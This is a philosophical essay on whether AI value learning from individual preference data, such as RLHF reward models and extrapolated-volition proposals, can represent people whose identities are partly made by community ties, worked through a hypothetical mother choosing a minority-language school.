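# Should Value Learning for AI Represent People as Socially Constituted Selves?

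## What value learning records, and what a socially constituted self would be

Value learning is AI research that tries to infer from human data what an AI system should aim at or respect, instead of having engineers write it by hand. Most of that data comes from individuals. A developer asks people one at a time which of several outputs is better, pools their answers, and trains a system to produce more of what they chose. Some philosophers, usually communitarian or relational ones, doubt that this procedure can describe everyone it covers. In their view, unchosen ties to a family, a people, a faith or a language can partly make a person who she is, and a list of her preferences may omit or misrepresent those ties. Whether AI systems should represent such ties differently depends on what exactly the procedure records and on what the philosophers are claiming, since people use the phrase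 "socially constituted self" for at least three different claims.

### From a choice to a score

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of a machine's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. For language models, a person reads a prompt and two replies and marks the reply she prefers. The developer stores the prompt, the winning reply and the losing reply as one row, and many thousands of these rows make up the preference data.

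The developer then fits a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a reply and gives out a single number. The formula that links those numbers to people's choices comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

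In the last stage, the developer trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of what annotators are for, that almost all the questions about the annotators still apply to these methods.

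Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers reward correctness directly. For open-ended tasks, they have begun using another model to grade replies against a written rubric, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. Still, *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of feedback when a program cannot check the answer, as is the case for most questions about how to raise a child.

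### Who answered, and in what capacity

A hypothetical user, Maite, grew up in a minority-language community and asks an AI assistant which of two primary schools would be better for her son. It gives her two replies. One recommends the larger school, which teaches in the majority language and has better exam results. The other recommends the smaller school, where the teachers use her language. She marks the second reply as better, which adds one row to the dataset.

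The row in the data is the same whatever her reason for picking the school. She may have picked it because small classes suit the boy, or because she wants him to be able to talk to his grandmother. Or she may know that the school will close if a few more families leave, and feel that she owes it to her neighbours to stay.

The usual pooled model also has no term for who answered, since the formula above assigns scores to replies and has no symbol for a person. The same is true of the loss function in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which was used for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Its only data are prompts, preferred replies and rejected replies. Suppose that a hundred people compare the two school replies and eighty favour the larger school. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is about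 1.39 points, the natural logarithm of 80/20. The gap would be the same whether all hundred people were unsure and each had a four-in-five chance of favouring the larger school, or eighty were certain of the larger school and twenty speakers of Maite's language were certain of the other.

On the usual reading of the model, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out, differences between annotators are only random bias around a value everyone shares. More data of the same kind may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more replies. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine replies but broke each one into pairs before fitting the model.

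This gap in the model is a design choice, and researchers have proposed ways to fill it. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) add a variable for the annotator's hidden context and let the score depend on it, so a reply could score high for Maite and low for somebody else. They suggest that the variable might represent a person's lived experience or the style of response she likes. Those are very different things to know about someone, but the method does not have to separate them, because it needs only information that helps distinguish one person's choices from another's.

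Even if we knew which annotator answered a question, we would still not know in what role she answered it. Coyne distinguishes three roles. She can extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time for, in which case she should answer as they would. She can supply evidence about the facts or about what her community believes. Or she can exercise authority, as a member of a small legislature whose verdicts bind the designers even when they disagree. The wording of the question pushes people towards one role or another. "Which best fits company policy?" invites the annotator to stand in for the designers, but a question that addresses her as her community's representative and asks how she would trade off helpfulness against harm does not.

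Actual instructions differ on this point. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked about forty contractors to infer what the user who wrote the prompt had wanted, and they acknowledge that the resulting preferences reflect the instructions, that it was a paid job, and who was paying. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents the Community Alignment dataset, told its 3,603 annotators in five countries to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". Maite would have been guessing at a stranger's wishes on InstructGPT and speaking only for herself on Community Alignment. Neither study would have asked her to answer as a speaker of her language, though she could have done so privately.

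*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this "hidden context", meaning information that annotators used in judging but that the model never receives as input. Outsiders can seldom reconstruct it afterwards. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which cites an analysis by Chalkidis, the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. This is one reason InstructGPT remains a useful worked example despite its age.

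### Three claims in one phrase

In its weakest sense, "socially constituted" means that society caused a person's values. Maite cares about the language because her parents spoke it to her and her neighbours sang in it. Hardly anyone would deny this, and it isn't a problem for preference data. The row leaves out the history behind her preference, but a preference with a social origin predicts choices as well as any other.

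A different claim concerns what her values are about. Maite may want the language to survive after her own death, when she will get no enjoyment from it. This is an other-regarding preference, meaning one about how things go for other people or for a group. A preference record can hold it, provided that someone shows her two replies that differ in what they would mean for the group. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, and much of it was text that OpenAI's customers had typed into a test interface, which means few of those comparisons can have depended on the fate of a small language. But this reflects which questions the developers asked, and does not show that a comparison is unable to express a concern for a group.

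The disputed claim is that Maite's membership is part of who she is. A constitutive attachment, in this sense, is a tie whose loss would change the person and not only her level of satisfaction. Each comparison in preference data presupposes a person choosing between two options, and the identity claim is about that person. If the language is part of the standpoint from which Maite judges schools, then treating it as a feature she weighs against exam results may misdescribe her. This is close to what the political philosopher Michael Sandel argued about attachments that people discover rather than choose. A defender of preference data can reply that if membership matters to her that much, it will be visible in her choices, because she will favour the language in nearly every pair and no improvement in exam results will move her. But a woman who merely liked the language very much could make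 the same choices, with the same large gap in scores. The disagreement starts over whether any difference between the two women matters in practice.

In the 2017 procedure, the contractors could pick the better of two clips, mark them as equally good, or report that they couldn't compare them. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip but left incomparable pairs out of the data. This loses little when the clips show a simulated robot. But Maite might refuse to say what exam results would make up for her son never learning the language. The same rule would discard her refusal, even though it may be better evidence for the identity claim than any choice she could make.

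Some of the claims about cause, subject matter and identity can be true of a person while others are false. A linguist may devote her career to saving a language she first heard at university, in which case her values are about a group to which she does not belong. A convert chose her faith but may say that without it she would be somebody else. A man from Maite's own village may have dropped the language at eighteen and never missed it. So people can have unchosen attachments, ones they were born or raised into, that are not constitutive, and they can also choose attachments that are. Data on where people come from will therefore not show which of them have attachments of the disputed kind.

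### Predicting, representing, deciding

How much the identity claim matters also depends on how the data will be used, and it may matter very little for predicting choices. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the held-out labellers 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. Two labellers agreed with each other about as often, at roughly 73%. This is decent evidence that the method generalizes across contractors within a small, screened and mostly English-speaking team, but it is weak evidence about Maite, who might be harder to predict. If she were, a reasonable remedy would be to collect more data from people like her and use a model that can distinguish them from everyone else, which wouldn't require settling what her self consists of.

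Representing her reasons requires more, and the difference matters when circumstances change. If the small school switched to teaching in the majority language, a mother who had chosen it for its class sizes would keep her son there, but one who had chosen it for the grandmother's sake might not. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar case. An assistant handling a teacher's correspondence refuses a student an extension after a family emergency, because the teacher had always refused such requests before. The teacher would have agreed this time, since care for the student outweighed the rule, but the assistant knew only the past decisions and not the values behind them. The paper therefore defines values, goals and preferences separately: values are guiding principles that hold across situations, goals are what a person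 pursues in a particular situation, and preferences are rankings of the options at hand. It adds that a goal may not reveal the values behind it.

One could ask people for their reasons. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) reports a study in which 104 annotators rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender for harm and wrote down why. Sixty of them first had a short guided conversation about their own experience. Those sixty drew more on what they knew from their own lives and less on the literal wording of the posts. Their ratings were also higher, averaging 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 in the comparison group. The study is preliminary, and it used posts chosen because a reader's background was likely to change the reading. The higher ratings might also reflect guesses about what the researchers hoped to find, although disagreement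 among annotators rose too, which counts somewhat against that. Even so, the reasons people gave depended partly on what they had just been asked to think about, so a comment box under each comparison would not by itself give a neutral record of Maite's reasons.

Even if an assistant could predict Maite's choices perfectly and state her reasons in words she would accept, someone would still have to decide what authority her attachment to the language has. The assistant might treat it as one wish to balance against others, as a limit on what it may suggest, or as something open to question, say if the boy is miserable at the small school. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that no amount of data about existing choices can answer a question like this, because people can be mistaken and what they choose does not settle what an AI system ought to do. He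 also argues that instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values are different targets, and that a developer has to choose among them on moral grounds.

The causal claim does no harm to prediction, but it matters for how much weight a preference should get. If Maite had chosen the majority-language school because teachers used to punish her for speaking her own language in class, that preference would predict her behaviour as well as any other, yet many people would hesitate to give it the same weight. Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority also helps here. A witness gives others reason to believe something through what she says, whereas a person with authority gives them reason to act because of who she is. He thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just by holding the job, and he looks for it in representative selection together with the designers'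 consent. Whether a member of a small community has a standing that a hired contractor lacks, at least over replies that concern the community, is a question about membership that fitting a reward model does not address.

A critic who says that preference data cannot capture a socially constituted self may therefore be wrong about prediction and still have a case about reasons or authority. The two camps often fail to address each other's claims, because one is defending the predictions made from preference data while the other is disputing its use as a description of people.

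### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Researchers in the field rarely say which of these tasks they have in mind, or even what they take values to be. The most systematic evidence comes from *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 94 papers on value alignment. Two readers scored each paper against a list of questions drawn from philosophy, anthropology and sociology. The review found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. It also found that most of the papers treated values as individual rather than collective, which is the finding most relevant to people like Maite.

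The individual-or-collective item is also the least reliable of the three. In the review's reliability table, readers gave the same answer to it 60.8% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.028. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement, so readers did scarcely better than chance on this item. Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers fall on one side, but the adjusted measure that Smart and colleagues supply for such cases is only 0.215. They put average agreement at around 85%, while the fifteen items in the table average about 70%. Readers agreed more on the other two items, with 85.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.467 on preferences against principles, and 75.1% and 0.221 on whether a paper defines values.

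Some of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguity in the question. If a paper pools the answers of a thousand separate people, one careful reader might classify it as individual because of how it collects its data, while another might classify it as collective because of what it produces.

The selection of papers also calls for caution. Smart and colleagues started from four much-cited works, including the 2017 robot paper and the InstructGPT paper, and gathered 576 papers that cite them before narrowing the set. A sample built from papers citing RLHF work will naturally lean towards preferences, so the 82% is not an estimate for all thinking about AI and values. Hegemann and colleagues repeat the 79% and 82% figures but also confine them to these papers. The sample covers 2016 to 2024, so it misses more recent work such as Community Alignment. That dataset's instruction to consult only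 one's own opinion is better evidence that value learning involves questioning people as individuals than the review's count is.

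## The case that individual preferences are enough

Preferentism is the view that preferences represent human values well enough to be the target of alignment. A preferentist can grant that today's preference data is thin, and that developers mostly ask people about matters on which no community's future depends, but she treats these as faults in how the data is collected. In her view, a person's preferences already include whatever that person wants for her family, her people or her faith, so a system that learned them properly would need no separate way to represent Maite's tie to her language. The case is part technical and part moral, and the two parts sometimes conflict.

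### Preferences over whole worlds

Decision theorists use the word "preference" for any ranking of outcomes, while in ordinary speech it means something small, like a taste for short replies. An outcome can be a whole state of the world, including parts the person will never see. A person's utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes she ranks higher, so it can rank worlds by whether a language, a congregation or a family survives in them, just as it can rank them by how much money she has.

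Suppose Maite considers four futures, which differ in whether her son gets good exam results and whether anyone still speaks her language in 2150. She most prefers the future with both and least prefers the future with neither. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, derived numbers from choices between gambles. Using their method, we give the best future a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. We then ask Maite what chance of the best future, with the worst future otherwise, would be exactly as good to her as knowing for certain that the language survives and her son does badly. If she answers 80%, that future has a utility of 0.8. If she answers 30% for the future in which he does well and the language dies out, that one has a utility of 0.3. These numbers reflect a wish about something that will happen long after her death, and show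 that the language's survival matters more to her than the exams.

Some attachments may not fit into a utility function. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, an economic analysis of whose goals an AI system should serve, note that a utility function requires preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous. Completeness means that Maite can compare any two outcomes, and transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Continuity fails when one good has absolute priority over another. Maite's preferences would violate it if she refused every gamble that put the language at risk, however small the risk. She would then answer 100% to the question about the language surviving and her son doing badly. That would give this future a utility of 1, the same as the best future, even though she prefers the best one. A preferentist can reply that hardly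 anybody has such preferences. A mother who takes a job in the capital for two years accepts some risk to her son's fluency, even if she says the language has absolute priority.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell built a programme for AI on this broad sense of the word in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences, which starts out uncertain about what they are, and which treats human behaviour as its main evidence. It would learn a separate model for each person, and would not impose one ideal set of values. By preferences he means everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. To show how they can cover other people, he uses a simple formula:

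Alice's utility = Alice's own well-being + C × Bob's well-being

C measures how much Alice cares about Bob. It is positive if she wishes him well, zero if she is indifferent and negative if she wishes him harm. One could extend the formula to Maite by adding a term for every other speaker of her language, but this would not quite capture what she wants. If the other speakers would be equally well off after switching to the majority language, the formula would show no loss. To include her wish that the language itself survive, her utility has to depend directly on the language, as it does in the example of the four futures. Russell's definition of preferences permits that, although his formula covers only concern for other people's welfare.

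### Harsanyi's theorem

A system that serves many people also has to combine what it learns about them. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few modest-looking assumptions leave only one form for the combination. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the preferences of a planner who ranks outcomes for society meet them too. Everyone works with the same probabilities. Finally, if every single person is indifferent between two gambles, the planner is also indifferent. It follows that the planner's utility W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

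W(x) = a₁U₁(x) + a₂U₂(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x) + c

If two gambles give every person the same expected utility, the planner must value them equally, so the planner's valuation can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. A coin flip between two outcomes is worth the average of their values, both to each person and to the planner. To preserve all such averages, the planner's valuation must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. If the planner must also favour any outcome that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

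This means that a group can enter the calculation only through the preferences of individuals, and a preferentist thinks that no separate term for the group is needed. Suppose that every person, after considering everything she cares about, is indifferent between a future with Maite's language and one without it. A planner who still favoured the future with the language would break the rule about unanimous indifference. But if even one speaker minds losing the language, the loss counts in the total through her utility.

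The theorem assumes that the planner can rank every pair of outcomes, which Korinek and Balwit treat as a benchmark that no real society meets. They would align AI systems only with the partial ranking on which people generally agree, and they expect agreement to shrink as groups get larger. That ranking may well not cover whether to keep a small language alive at some public cost. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. Even equal weights, which sound fair, require the developer to first decide how to make one person's numbers comparable with another's, because each person's utility scale is arbitrary.

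That decision can go badly wrong. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a forum post on what goal to give a powerful AI, examines a proposal to rescale everyone's utilities to the same variance before adding them. In its example, a man called Bob gives top utility to one exact outcome and bottom utility to all others. His ratings barely vary, so the rescaling stretches them. With a million possible outcomes, Bob's favourite would end up about 1,000 points above the rest, while somebody who rated half the outcomes good and half bad would have only 2 points between them. Bob could then outvote nearly 500 such people. With enough possible outcomes he could outvote billions, which is the danger the post describes for a powerful AI. A fanatic about one exact form of community life would resemble Bob, but a speaker content with any of the many futures in which her language survives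 would not. The example counts against one method of setting weights and leaves the theorem intact, but it shows that "add up everyone's preferences" is not a complete procedure without an acceptable way to set the weights.

### Why only people count

The usual argument that a planner should be indifferent whenever every person is indifferent rests on ethical individualism, the view that groups matter morally only through what they do for the individuals affected. For example, a language has no feelings, and its loss is bad because people wanted it to continue or needed it to understand their grandparents, to pray or to get by in their own village.

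People who hold this view can still care about groups. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka argued in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) that minority cultures deserve protection because individuals need a secure culture to have meaningful options. An official could defend the small school on those grounds without assuming that the community has a good beyond that of its members.

Kymlicka's argument, however, is about what people need, which can differ from what they prefer. Maite's son is too young to have a view on whether he should be able to talk to his grandmother in ten years, but he may have a strong interest in being able to. An ethical individualist can count this interest directly. A strict preferentist can count it only through his mother's wishes for him or through his later preferences, which will depend on the school she picks. So someone could accept ethical individualism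 and still think that preferences are the wrong thing to learn.

Individualists also appeal to the separateness of persons. Each person has only her own life to live, and a gain elsewhere does not compensate her for a loss. If the boy is miserable at the small school, no benefit to the language will compensate him. Robert Nozick concluded in 1974 that there is no social entity whose good could repay an individual's sacrifice. But the separateness of persons is hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's sum. John Rawls had used it against utilitarianism in 1971, because adding up utilities allows many small gains to outweigh one person's grave loss. Preferentists who take it seriously therefore need limits on the sum. Rights are the obvious candidate, and Gabriel describes them as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that resist aggregation. He suspects that respect for rights may be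 difficult to guarantee in systems that learn mainly by optimising a score.

A more practical argument, and perhaps the most persuasive, is that somebody has to state what a community wants, and that person may be mistaken, self-interested, or familiar only with the members who come to meetings. Korinek and Balwit argue that even a perfect altruist who runs an AI system according to what she believes society prefers becomes a dictator, despite her intentions, whenever her belief is wrong or society changes its mind. If a developer asks each family in Maite's village the school question, no elder can report that the village is unanimous when a third of the parents disagree. This protection matters most to members whom their own group treats badly.

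Asking everyone protects Maite less than it seems to, because her neighbours have preferences about her. Gabriel, citing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, warns that automatically counting preferences about other people's conduct can restrict those people's freedom. Harsanyi's sum counts a neighbour's wish that Maite keep her son at the small school alongside Maite's own wish, and there are many neighbours. In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi proposed excluding hostile preferences, such as those that come from malice or envy. But the neighbour bears Maite no ill will, so the neighbour's wish would still count.

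A developer could go further and leave out every preference about other people, which would also avoid counting some people's interests twice. But this would leave out the wish that the language survive, since a language survives only if others speak it. The real difficulty for preferentism seems to be that the preferences that let it represent an attachment to a group are the same kind that weaken its protection of individuals.

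*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* offers a possible solution. Its main objection is that an AI that does whatever a large group wants gives no member meaningful influence over which preferences about her it adopts. A capable system could get around most constraints, so what matters to a member is what the system wants for her. If designers gave each person that influence, the neighbours' wish for the language to survive could still count, and an assistant might act on it by helping the school find teachers. But Maite would have a special say over any preference about where her son goes to school. The two kinds of preference are not always easy to separate, because the school closes if enough parents use their say to leave. Still, this compromise is better than deleting other-regarding preferences altogether, and it still relies only on individual preferences.

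### What people would want on reflection

Actual preferences may be ill-informed, and hardship can distort them. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others. A woman whose teachers made her ashamed of her language may sincerely prefer that her children never learn it. Preferentists usually respond by relying on the preferences people would have under better conditions instead of the ones they have now.

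The most ambitious proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what goal to give a superintelligent AI. He begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would estimate what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agree.

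Each person's volition includes only the desires she would want it to include. It would leave out the ashamed speaker's shame if she would disown it on reflection, and keep Maite's attachment if she would stand by it. Agreement also depends on how strong and clear preferences are, not only on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky writes that a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. This is some comfort to minorities, but 10% of humanity is now about 800 million people, so a much smaller community like Maite's would have to rely on the majority not caring much.

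The clause about growing up together matters most for socially constituted selves. Yudkowsky explains that the AI should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. The extrapolation has to include the predictable effects people have on one another, partly for accuracy and partly to capture the social influences that make people kinder. Critics who say preferentism assumes a solitary chooser therefore have a fair complaint about much preference data, but not about CEV, the best-known proposal for idealising preferences.

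However, it matters a great deal whom the extrapolated Maite grows up with. Yudkowsky means humanity as a whole. Her attachment to her language may fade if she spends her imagined extra decades among billions of people who don't speak it, but it may deepen, and perhaps harden, if she spends them with the other speakers. Both versions of her know more than she does now and have grown up farther together with others, so a designer who chooses those others partly decides what Maite will turn out to want.

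A similar doubt arises about distance, Yudkowsky's word for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer from an isolated people, and asks whether today's Fred would recognise future Freds who had learned so much and given up so many of his people's beliefs. If some of those beliefs partly make Fred who he is, the extrapolation may produce the wishes of a wiser successor rather than Fred's own. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to let distant selves veto things much more readily than they can demand them, though by the end of the essay he is less sure that this rule belongs in the initial design. The rule would reduce the danger that the AI pushes Fred's people towards a future they cannot understand, but it doesn't address whether the successor still counts as Fred.

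Extrapolation also weakens the argument about spokesmen. Asking each person was appealing partly because nobody else gets to say what she wants. Yudkowsky would keep that rule between human beings. He holds that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over his protests. Yudkowsky relaxes the rule for a superintelligent AI, which he thinks calls for different precautions. But the further a system moves from what Maite tells it towards what she would want if she were wiser, the more it resembles the elder who claims to know what the village really wants.

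### Can one person's volition stand alone?

Yudkowsky also considers extrapolating each person separately and giving everyone her own result, but he rejects this as a starting point out of caution. Separately extrapolated individuals could not rewrite the rules about how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. A collective process could later hand decisions over to individuals, but an individual process could not make the opposite change. He also argues that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human. That idea comes from her parents (and, he says, her genes), and a process that relied only on the infant's own mind might turn her into something else. This is a concession in an otherwise preference-based proposal, because at the start of life other people's wishes for a person have to fill in for wishes she does not have.

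In a discussion under *Managing risks while trying to do good*, a forum post about the harm that well-meaning people cause, one commenter held that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a bad goal because it amounts to doing what a group wants. He argued that groups and individuals are completely different types of things, so there is no reason to expect that what a group wants will be good for its members. He compared a group and its members to a man, Steve, and his cells. Doing what Steve wants could kill every one of his cells, for example if he wanted to upload his mind to a computer.

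Another participant doubted that the line between groups and individuals is so sharp. He argued that people cooperate to make up a group just as cells cooperate to make up a person. Computing his volition in isolation would fail, he said, because it would leave out his friends and everyone they care about. He could not know what he wanted without deliberating with the people he meant to live among, since any answer he reached alone would probably clash with theirs. Because his friends have friends, he expected that the calculation would eventually have to include everyone on earth.

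The first commenter conceded that he would not be very surprised if it were impossible to extrapolate a person without information about other people. But he denied that this makes a group the same kind of thing as an individual. Even if a cell were impossible to understand in isolation, it wouldn't follow that what Steve wants is good for the cell. His opponent answered that he cared a great deal about his own cells and would accept no future that lost the information in them. The first commenter admitted that he had misjudged his opponent, but pointed out that whether a man's cells survive then depends on the facts about that man and isn't guaranteed by definition.

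The first commenter seems right on the narrow point. Modelling Maite's wishes requires information about her mother, her neighbours and the rest of the village, but that doesn't give the village wishes of its own or authority over hers. A preferentist can therefore accept much of what relational philosophers say about how people come to want things and still hold that each person's volition is the thing to respect. However, this reply doesn't answer one part of the objection. The second participant also claimed that some of his wishes don't exist until he has deliberated with others. If so, he has no finished individual volition for a system to look up, however much it knows about his friends.

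A more conciliatory view in the same thread, *Managing risks while trying to do good*, was that the volition of humanity need not put the group ahead of its members. It could include boundaries around individuals and smaller groups, each with more influence inside its own boundary, somewhat like homes or countries. For Maite, this would mean a sphere for her household and a wider one for the speakers of her language. The suggestion is still a sketch, and it needs a rule for cases like the school, which lies inside both spheres.

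### What a utility function can express and what data can recover

The argument from expressive range shows that some utility function represents Maite's attachment, but not that anyone could find that function from data about her. Gabriel points to a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy in 2000. Any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The set always includes a function that scores all outcomes equally, because under that function whatever Maite does is as good as anything else she might have done.

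Assumptions about how rational people are will narrow the set, but they are controversial. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it. Maite's choice of the small school is equally consistent with her valuing the language and choosing sensibly, and with her caring only about exam results and badly misjudging the two schools. They argued that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because some absurd accounts of a person are as simple as the true one. People also choose only among the options they meet. Gabriel points out that some situations, such as emergencies, matter morally but seldom show up in behaviour. The death of a language is another example, since it happens at most once.

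Utility functions are so general that saying Maite's attachments fit one can tell us little about them. Suppose she picks the small school over the large one, the large one over a church school, and the church school over the small one. No utility function over schools fits those choices. But if the description of an outcome may include what she turned down, then "the small school instead of the large one" and "the small school instead of the church school" are different outcomes, and a function can easily be written to fit. With enough detail of this kind, any life maximises some utility function. The claim that her attachments fit one then rules out nothing she might do, so it is hardly evidence that the function describes them well. If outcomes are described more coarsely, the claim does rule out some behaviour, but it may be false. Korinek and Balwit cite psychological work on how people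 juggle several goals whose importance shifts over time, which may produce behaviour that no utility function over these coarser outcomes fits.

Defenders sometimes answer that the utility function was never meant to explain anything. In a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, Yudkowsky recalled that expected utility began as a summary of any decisions that meet certain consistency conditions, with what someone wants deduced from what they decide. In his 2004 essay, he also grants that human psychology does not run on utility functions. This is a reasonable answer to a psychologist, but it helps a developer much less, because her system has to act in cases that Maite has never faced. A summary of past decisions gives no guidance in those cases until somebody adds an assumption about which features of the outcomes Maite cares about.

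The better answer is to collect richer data. Russell's machine would do more than watch people. In a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues published in 2016, the person knows what she wants, the machine does not, and both do well only to the extent that she gets it, so both gain when the machine asks and she teaches it. In Maite's case, a developer could separate reasons that usually come together. He could ask her to choose between a large school that teaches in her language and a small one that teaches in the majority language, which would show whether class size was what mattered. He could describe two schools that are equally good for her son, one of which will close if the boy goes elsewhere. He could also record a refusal to compare as an answer, and ask the same questions again after she has talked them over with her family.

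A few dozen questions of this sort would probably reveal more about her attachment than thousands of ordinary comparisons between chatbot replies, and none of them requires a new theory of the self. They might still fail to distinguish her from a woman who merely likes the language very much, but they would answer most of the complaint that preference data ignores communities. However, the developer who writes the questions first needs some idea of which ties matter to people like Maite, and how they matter. If he thinks of schools as combinations of exam results and class sizes, he will not ask what happens if three more families leave, and collecting more answers to his other questions won't make up for it.

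## The case that some attachments are not preferences

Communitarian philosophers doubt that Maite's tie to the language is a preference, so they would object even if a developer asked better questions and learned more about what she prefers. They developed this view around 1980 as a criticism of liberal political theory, especially John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls himself opposed adding up people's preferences, so both the communitarian argument and the liberal replies to it need some adapting before they apply to preference data.

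### A self that stands behind its choices

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not, or even what they would care about. He called this imagined situation the original position. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Michael Sandel argued that it presupposes a particular picture of the person. He condensed the argument two years later in "The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self", which Farrelly (2004) reprints in *Contemporary Political Theory*.

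Sandel uses the term "unencumbered self" for a person whose identity is settled before she wants anything. She always stands at some distance from her aims, and the most important fact about her is that she can choose. Sandel traces this idea to Kant, who thought that a will governed only by its desires would not be free. Sandel grants that the idea is attractive, since it means that nobody's birth dictates her purposes. An unencumbered self can join a choir or a political party and cooperate with the other members, but she cannot belong to any community in a way that would put her identity at stake if she left.

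Sandel thinks people lose something when they see themselves like this. He holds that some loyalties have moral force partly because living by them is inseparable from understanding oneself as this particular person, a member of this family or this people. Nobody agreed to these loyalties, yet they imply that I owe some people "more than justice requires or even permits". He argues that a person incapable of such ties would lack character and moral depth, and would be no freer for it. On this account, Maite discovered that the language mattered by thinking about the life she was already living, rather than picking it from a list of possible commitments.

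The same essay also argues against Rawls from within his own theory. Rawls permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, partly because he thinks nobody deserves her talents and so treats them as a common asset. Sandel answers that even if a talent is mine only by accident, it doesn't follow that it belongs to all of us. Rawls would first need to establish which people share a moral tie, and Sandel argues that he can't do this with a theory that starts from detached choosers. A developer who pools a hundred people's comparisons into one score can easily answer a similar objection, because all hundred will use the same assistant, which is reason enough to consult them whatever their ties to one another. The argument about the self is the more serious challenge to value learning.

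Sandel still defends this view in an interview, Gardels (2026), *The Vulnerability Of The Liberal Neutral State*. He contrasts a "consumerist" idea of freedom, choosing whatever best matches my wants, with a "civic" one, having a say over our common life. An example from Sandel (1997), *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic*, a lecture to lawyers, shows how the two can conflict. The American reformer Louis Brandeis wanted to let Gillette fix the retail price of its razors so that small druggists could survive against the chain stores. Shoppers would pay more, but Brandeis cared about keeping a class of independent shopkeepers who could act as citizens. Thurman Arnold, who took charge of federal antitrust enforcement in 1938, by contrast judged such practices by their effect on consumer prices.

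A record of what shoppers buy would support Arnold, even if the same shoppers would have voted with Brandeis. The example is a good reason not to infer people's values from their purchases or clicks. But a preferentist can respond by asking people about towns as well as razors, so the example does not yet show that anything people care about falls outside their preferences.

### Debts, worth and shared goods

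In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that a person can work out what to do only once she knows which stories she is already part of. She is born somebody's daughter, a citizen of some town and a member of some people, and these roles bring debts and expectations. One of his examples is a young German, born after 1945, who believes that what the Nazis did to Jews has no bearing on his own relations with Jewish contemporaries. MacIntyre thinks this is a moral mistake, even though the German took no part in the crimes and never agreed to take on any obligation.

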